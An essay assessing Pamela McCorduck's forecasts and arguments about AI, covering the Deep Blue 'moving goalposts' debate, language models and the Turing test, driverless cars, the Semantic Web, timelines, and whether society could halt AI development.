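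The evidence for the version on page 423 is good. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) described the same pattern, in which AI research seemed to have achieved very little even though it had produced useful and widespread technologies. But critics were not the only people who dropped the label. After the AI winter of the late 1980s, some researchers avoided the term because it had a bad reputation. A legislative assistant in Washington told McCorduck in 1983 that IBM had approved large government spending on new computers, provided nobody called them AI machines.

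The paradox is a weaker defense of the founders than of the field. Simon and Minsky had promised general intelligence, which was one of the problems still unsolved in 2004, so it was fair to judge them by that promise.

### Did the standard move after Deep Blue?

The version on page 204 needs different evidence. To show that critics moved the standard, one has to find people who treated a task as proof of intelligence beforehand and took it back afterward. Deep Blue is the best case to try it on, and the argument went on for years. Dennett and Dreyfus (2005) published a debate titled *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*

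Critics objected that the machine won by brute force. According to an essay on the Washington Examiner's website, the computer adds up the good and bad features of each position it could reach a few moves ahead, then picks the move that leads to the highest total. The essay argues that this is not AI, because AI meant getting a machine to emulate human thinking. According to American Heritage, most people eventually took the match to show only that chess comes down to a mass of calculations.

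On her web page, McCorduck counted a machine as thinking if it makes difficult judgments, chooses among plausible alternatives and acts on the choice. Deep Blue did all of that. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher van Gelder (1997) argued that brute force alone could not have won. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking five moves ahead for each side means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 million billion. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed some 160 days for a single move. It had to ignore nearly all of the sequences, using rules of thumb from a team that included a grandmaster. Van Gelder concluded that it had real intelligence, but only in one formal domain.

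This proves less than it seems to. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips any line of play that cannot change the final choice. In the best case it cuts those sequences to about 105 million, which would take half a second to search. Getting near the best case means looking at good moves first, which takes some knowledge of chess, but the shortcut itself takes none. Drew McDermott's position in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* seems more sensible. He agreed that the machine was not intelligent, but thought the usual argument for saying so was faulty and rested on a misunderstanding of AI's goals.

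Some people clearly did change their standard for intelligence. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, and added, "That's impossible." In the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, he offered a pawn as bait, and the machine didn't take it. Its play looked so human to him that he suspected someone was helping it and demanded printouts.

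But the objection to brute force was older than the result. Claude Shannon had distinguished brute-force chess programs from more selective ones in 1950. A text reproduced in Humanist's *Deep Blue and human intelligence* says of Deep Blue, "It doesn't think, it reacts," and then discusses where Kasparov "sees his advantage," so it probably predates the match. Critics like these had not changed their standard for intelligence after the result. IBM had reason to boast, but it also played down the machine's intelligence. Van Gelder suggests the company did not want the public to see it as Dr. Frankenstein.

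Even Kasparov could have dropped his standard for a good reason. He had assumed that nothing could master chess without a broad understanding of the world, and Deep Blue mastered it without one. Hayes (2012) asked in *American Scientist* whether AI would produce mindlike machines or show how much a mindless machine can do. If chess turned out to need less of a mind than people thought, it was right to stop using it as a test. The theorist Mihai Nadin similarly argued in *AI & Society* in 2023 for judging machine intelligence partly by the energy and data it uses, which would give a principled reason to reclassify Deep Blue.

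McCorduck gave the critics some support in a short piece for the website Edge, where she wrote that the central issue was "the social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking.'" If society decides what the word means, someone who denies that a chess computer thinks has not made a factual mistake.

To avoid the charge of moving the standard, a critic has to name the task beforehand and say how well the machine must do it. A critic who cares about the method must also say which methods don't count and how an outsider could tell whether one had been used. Nadin's proposal would need numerical limits on energy and data.

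René Descartes came close to meeting these conditions in 1637. He said that people could recognize a machine because it could not reply sensibly to whatever they said to it, and because it would do a few things well and others not at all. Deep Blue fails both tests as he originally stated them.

The philosopher John Searle avoided the charge in another way. In his Chinese Room argument, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that let him give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. McCorduck thought that later translation programs had "all but closed down" the argument, but Searle had assumed perfect performance from the start. Because his standard doesn't depend on performance, he never has to change it when programs improve, and no program could ever meet it.

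### Language models

The dispute has since moved to language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do well at the kind of conversation Descartes thought impossible for machines. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Critics answered that predicting words is not understanding, an objection much like the one they had made in 1997.

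Others set harder tests. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles grew beyond a certain size. A reply soon pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that in others the models had run out of space to write their answers. Better models can overturn an argument based on such failures, but they do not answer the objection to the method, which never depended on failure.

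Language models support one part of Dreyfus's critique and weaken another. Nobody writes out a language model's knowledge of the world as rules, so his complaint about symbolic AI looks better than it did in 2004. But language models run on digital computers and have no bodies, and they handle much of the everyday context that he said such machines could not. A defender could reply that they get this ability from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but it is a much smaller claim than the one in his book's title.

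## What did McCorduck expect in 2004, and what has happened since?

McCorduck made more modest forecasts than Simon and put dates on almost none of them. Most appear in the questions and answers on her web page for the 2004 edition, where she called herself an AI optimist "on the whole." She wrote that "significant AI will come to us, but not in a rush," and doubted that AI would spread as fast as observers such as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil believed.

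Her forecasts in the afterword itself are harder to identify. According to the publisher's description of the new edition, McCorduck expected AI to matter even more as the Web entered its next generation. On the web page she also refers readers to "my book" for her encounter with some robots in 2003, the dangers of AI, and an argument that people cannot refuse intelligent machines. The robot encounter must be in the afterword, because it happened after the original text was published in 1979. The other two subjects could be there or in the last chapters of the 1979 text. Asked what lay ahead, she broke off with "hey, read my book!" after starting to mention some visionary projects.

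| Expectation | Where she stated it | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters more as the Web develops | Afterword, according to the publisher; web page | No date | Happened |
| Driverless vehicles have "a way to go" | Web page | No date | Right for well over a decade; driverless taxis now carry the public |
| Robots help old people stay in their homes | Web page | No date | Mostly not yet |
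| The Semantic Web acts as a reference librarian | Web page | No date | The librarian exists, mostly without the Semantic Web |
| Robots beat the human football champions | Web page, reporting other people's goal | About 2050 | Not yet due |
| Significant AI arrives, "but not in a rush" | Web page | No date | Slow at first, then very fast |

### Robots and driverless cars

McCorduck does not name the 2003 meeting on her page, but it was probably the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held that August in Acapulco, Mexico. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported on two robots, Grace and George, that were being shipped to a robot challenge in the city. Their makers wanted them to work as a team. If one learned the way to the registration area, it would send the directions to the other electronically, so the second would not have to ask. Reid Simmons,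 who worked on them, thought robots should act in human ways, to spare people from having to act like machines. He predicted that robots would clean offices and help with health care at home.

McCorduck's list of AI's benefits included robots that would help elderly people live independently a little longer. Robot vacuum cleaners are now common, but few elderly people have a machine that can help them dress or bathe.

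When readers complained that she had been too negative about the robots she met, McCorduck pointed to the DARPA race that Dreyfus also mentioned on the radio. She noted that some vehicles never started. But she said the course was 30 miles long when it was 142, which made the evidence for caution look weaker than it was. By her figure, the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, completed about a quarter of the course. It actually completed about 5 percent.

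The 2004 race was good evidence of what driverless vehicles could do at the time, but it gave little indication of how fast they would improve. Several vehicles finished the 2005 race, only 19 months later. Driverless travel on ordinary streets took much longer. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020.

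On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Fridman told McCorduck that Elon Musk expected mass deployment of autonomous vehicles within a year. She said they would come, but not that soon, and added, "I wish." She was right, since the Phoenix service was small.

Driverless taxis are now in regular use. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

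These results bear on the worries about driverless cars in McCorduck's memoir. She reported that Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, thought the industry was moving too quickly from driver assistance to full automation, without enough experience. Shaw thought society would be better off with cars that helped a human driver. McCorduck asked what team of programmers could anticipate every situation a car might meet. The crash figures count against Shaw's conclusion, but the construction closure is the sort of situation McCorduck was asking about.

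Robots have further to go in football. RoboCup, an international robot competition that began in 1997, set the goal of beating the human World Cup champions by the middle of the century. McCorduck reported this as AI's next big goal after chess but did not say whether she expected researchers to reach it. Meanwhile, she wrote, scientists were using football robots to learn about physical coordination, teamwork and tactics under stress.

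In June 2025, teams of humanoid robots played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control. The robots often fell over, and helpers carried some of them off on stretchers. They played worse than schoolchildren would, but the deadline is still more than twenty years away. Chess took about fifty years by McCorduck's count, but that is a poor guide to how long football will take, because football robots have to keep their balance and chess programs don't.

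### The reference librarian

McCorduck's most specific expectation concerned the Semantic Web, a plan to make the Web's contents usable by programs. Its proposers included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Publishers would label facts in a standard form, such as "Pittsburgh / is in / Pennsylvania," and use shared vocabularies to define terms like "is in." Programs could then do symbolic AI across the whole Web, combining facts from different sites and following rules to draw conclusions from them.

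She expected the result to be like having the world's smartest reference librarian at hand. It would find what people needed "no matter how ill-formed your question is," and give some assurance that the answer was reliable.

The first half of the forecast has come true, since anyone with a phone can now put a vague, misspelled question to an AI system and usually get a useful answer. The Semantic Web contributed only a little to this. Many websites carry labels that help search engines show prices and opening hours, and Wikidata and Google keep large collections of facts in a similar form. But publishers never labeled most of what they wrote, and developers trained language models mainly on ordinary text.

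Signs of this appeared well before chatbots. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, relying heavily on text that people had written for other people. McCorduck watched on television and imagined Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Minsky smiling in her living room.

The second half of the forecast has gone less well. In "News Integrity in AI Assistants" (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent. Those assistants are now more than a year old, and later ones may do better. Still, McCorduck had hoped for something more reliable than the Web, and assistants like these added errors of their own.

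### "Not in a rush"

Nobody can show this forecast was wrong, because McCorduck gave no date and did not say what would count as significant. Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to test because they include dates, though neither date has arrived. In the memoir, McCorduck quotes him as saying in 2012 that AI would reach human levels by around 2029, and that by 2045 it would have multiplied our civilization's intelligence a billion-fold.

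Events favored McCorduck for a decade or more after 2004, but they no longer do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in an October 2025 paper of the same name. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". AI is also proving famous theorems, and it's hard to call this progress anything but a rush.

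Well-informed people still disagree about timescales. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, which is close to Kurzweil's date. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. So McCorduck may yet be right that Kurzweil's timescale was too short, but her doubt looks much less justified than it did in 2004.

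She also wrote that researchers were trying to design a general machine "even if that means sacrificing a bit of specialized intelligence." So far they have not had to make that sacrifice. Language models have become better at specialized work, such as mathematics and programming, while becoming more general.

Her worst misjudgment came later, in her 2019 memoir, and was about method. She wrote that machine-learning programs, which find patterns in large amounts of data, could not move from one subject to another and failed if conditions changed even slightly. More than one researcher had told her that machine learning had "pretty much run its course in terms of research." She suggested that the next frontier might be a return to symbolic methods, though she allowed that it might be something altogether different.

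Within about four years, people were using a single language model, built with machine learning, for legal questions, poems and computer code. McCorduck had made the same kind of mistake with the Semantic Web. Both times she expected progress to come from working with explicit symbols, the approach of the founders she knew best.

### Could people say no?

On the web page, McCorduck wrote that some people feared smart machines would eventually occupy humanity's ecological niche. Others thought the machines would make people smarter, as chess programs had made Kasparov a better player, or would take over the burden of managing the planet. She mentioned that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for a halt to AI and some other kinds of research. She agreed that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible" but believed the chance was worth taking because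 the benefits could be tremendous.

Her examples do not really support that judgment. Besides the robots for the elderly, she listed tiny sensors used to watch for terrorists at the 2003 Super Bowl, a machine that could tell a natural outbreak of disease from an attack, and software that monitored securities traders. These are all special-purpose systems, which people could have without building the smarter-than-human machines that made the scenarios dangerous. To justify the larger risk, she needed to name benefits that only those more powerful machines could provide and give some idea of how likely the bad outcomes were, but she did not do either.

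She went further and wrote, "I don't think we can say no." She argued that people have always honored the work of collecting, organizing and sharing knowledge, as libraries and encyclopedias do, because nobody can hold everything worth knowing in one head. She saw the Web as this generation's encyclopedia and expected the next Web to have intelligence built in. Intelligent machines therefore seemed to her to be part of a long human effort to learn more and live better.

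This is a convincing explanation of why people want such machines, and the success of AI systems that answer questions supports it. But people can refuse something they want very much. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers largely observed it until they had agreed on safety rules, although they wanted knowledge as much as anyone. McCorduck's history also describes a second tradition, which she called Hebraic and traced to the commandment against graven images. People in that tradition considered thinking machines wicked, so the wish to build them was never universal.

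The comparison with libraries also covers only AI that finds and explains information, not machines that act on their own, such as those that drive cars or choose targets. A society could welcome the first kind and still forbid the second.

McCorduck (2020), in *The Future*, compared the search for AI to the "innate wish to fly." The passage comes from the end of the memoir, and the Computer History Museum reprinted it. If the point is that people can't say no, flying is a poor example, because regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, even though people still wanted to fly.

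McCorduck gave a better argument elsewhere in the memoir. Her reply to the question of whether we could just pull the plug was "Who's we?" She argued that AI research was international, and that a country that gave it up alone would fall behind its rivals intellectually, politically and economically. This argument has held up well. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of technology, asked laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months, and none of the leading ones did.

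Competition makes stopping AI difficult but not impossible, as McCorduck accepted. She wrote that a consensus to halt it might possibly form, provided it was worldwide and people had thought it through over a long period. This is a retreat from "can't." She also thought it "unseemly for the privileged to bar research" that might bring knowledge and ease to the poor, but that objection concerns whether people should stop, not whether they could.

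McCorduck overstated one part of the case when she wrote that a nation that gave up AI would have to give up computing altogether and go back to index cards in shoeboxes. That might be true of a ban on everything anyone has ever called AI, but the proposals people now argue about are narrower. In "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development", Claims Journal (November 2026) described a suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits to block further development of only the most advanced models. A win for the nonprofits would not require anyone to give up a smartphone.

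### Her views from 2015 to 2019

By 2015, McCorduck had stopped arguing about whether AI would succeed. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event* (McCorduck, 2015), an essay for the website Edge, she wrote that people had developed a new mind to live beside their own. She expected it to exceed human intelligence in speed, breadth and depth.

The essay contains a milder version of her claim about saying no: "we can't seem to stop." This is easier to defend because it describes how people have behaved. Her explanation had also changed. She now thought people pursued AI because they longed to save themselves as a species, after every god they had prayed to had failed to protect them. She concluded that "we're trying" and that "we could fail."

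She put a lot of trust in AI100, a century-long study of AI's effects on society, based at Stanford and funded by the AI researcher Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary. In the memoir she praised the measured tone of its first report, from 2016, which she summarized as placing general intelligence "very distant on the horizon." Some of the best-qualified people in the field wrote the report, but this prediction has held up poorly.

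Kasparov and most observers believed that a human and a machine together played better chess than either alone, and McCorduck asked whether this was a model for the future or "only temporary." In chess it was temporary, because the programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds very little.

In the 2019 interview she refused to predict when breakthroughs would come. She said Simon had been "terrible about making these predictions," even though he was a sensible man. She pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton's work on training neural networks dated from 1986 but became useful only decades later, when computers were powerful enough. She also rejected Kurzweil's singularity, the moment when machines overtake people. She said machines had been smarter than people in some ways since the first adding machines, and there would be no single point where the two met.

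She was less patient with people who warned of extinction, such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. She attributed their alarm to the "male gaze," a term she borrowed from film criticism. These men had always been the smartest on the block, she thought, and now something might be smarter. That may explain why some of them were afraid, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. McCorduck herself had called the dangerous scenarios plausible in 2004. In the memoir she wrote that "complete control is a brittle illusion," and she still described human extinction through AI as possible, though unlikely and remote.

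By then she was more troubled by what people were doing with AI. She wrote about the Chinese government's surveillance of its citizens, companies that profited from spying on their users, and automated accounts that spread propaganda during the 2016 US election. She had once hoped that AI would be free of human prejudice, and commented, "How wrong I was." Programs that learned from millions of human decisions had also learned the bigotry in those decisions. Asked about her greatest worry, she answered, "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine."

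Accounts of her life say that in the memoir she also regretted not having called attention sooner to the ways people could misuse AI. She had an opportunity to do so in 2004, when she answered a question on her web page about Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal records for signs of terrorism. She replied that giving up some privacy for security was a trade-off, like using a credit card, and that the public should debate it seriously. But people choose to use a credit card, while the project would have searched their records without asking them.
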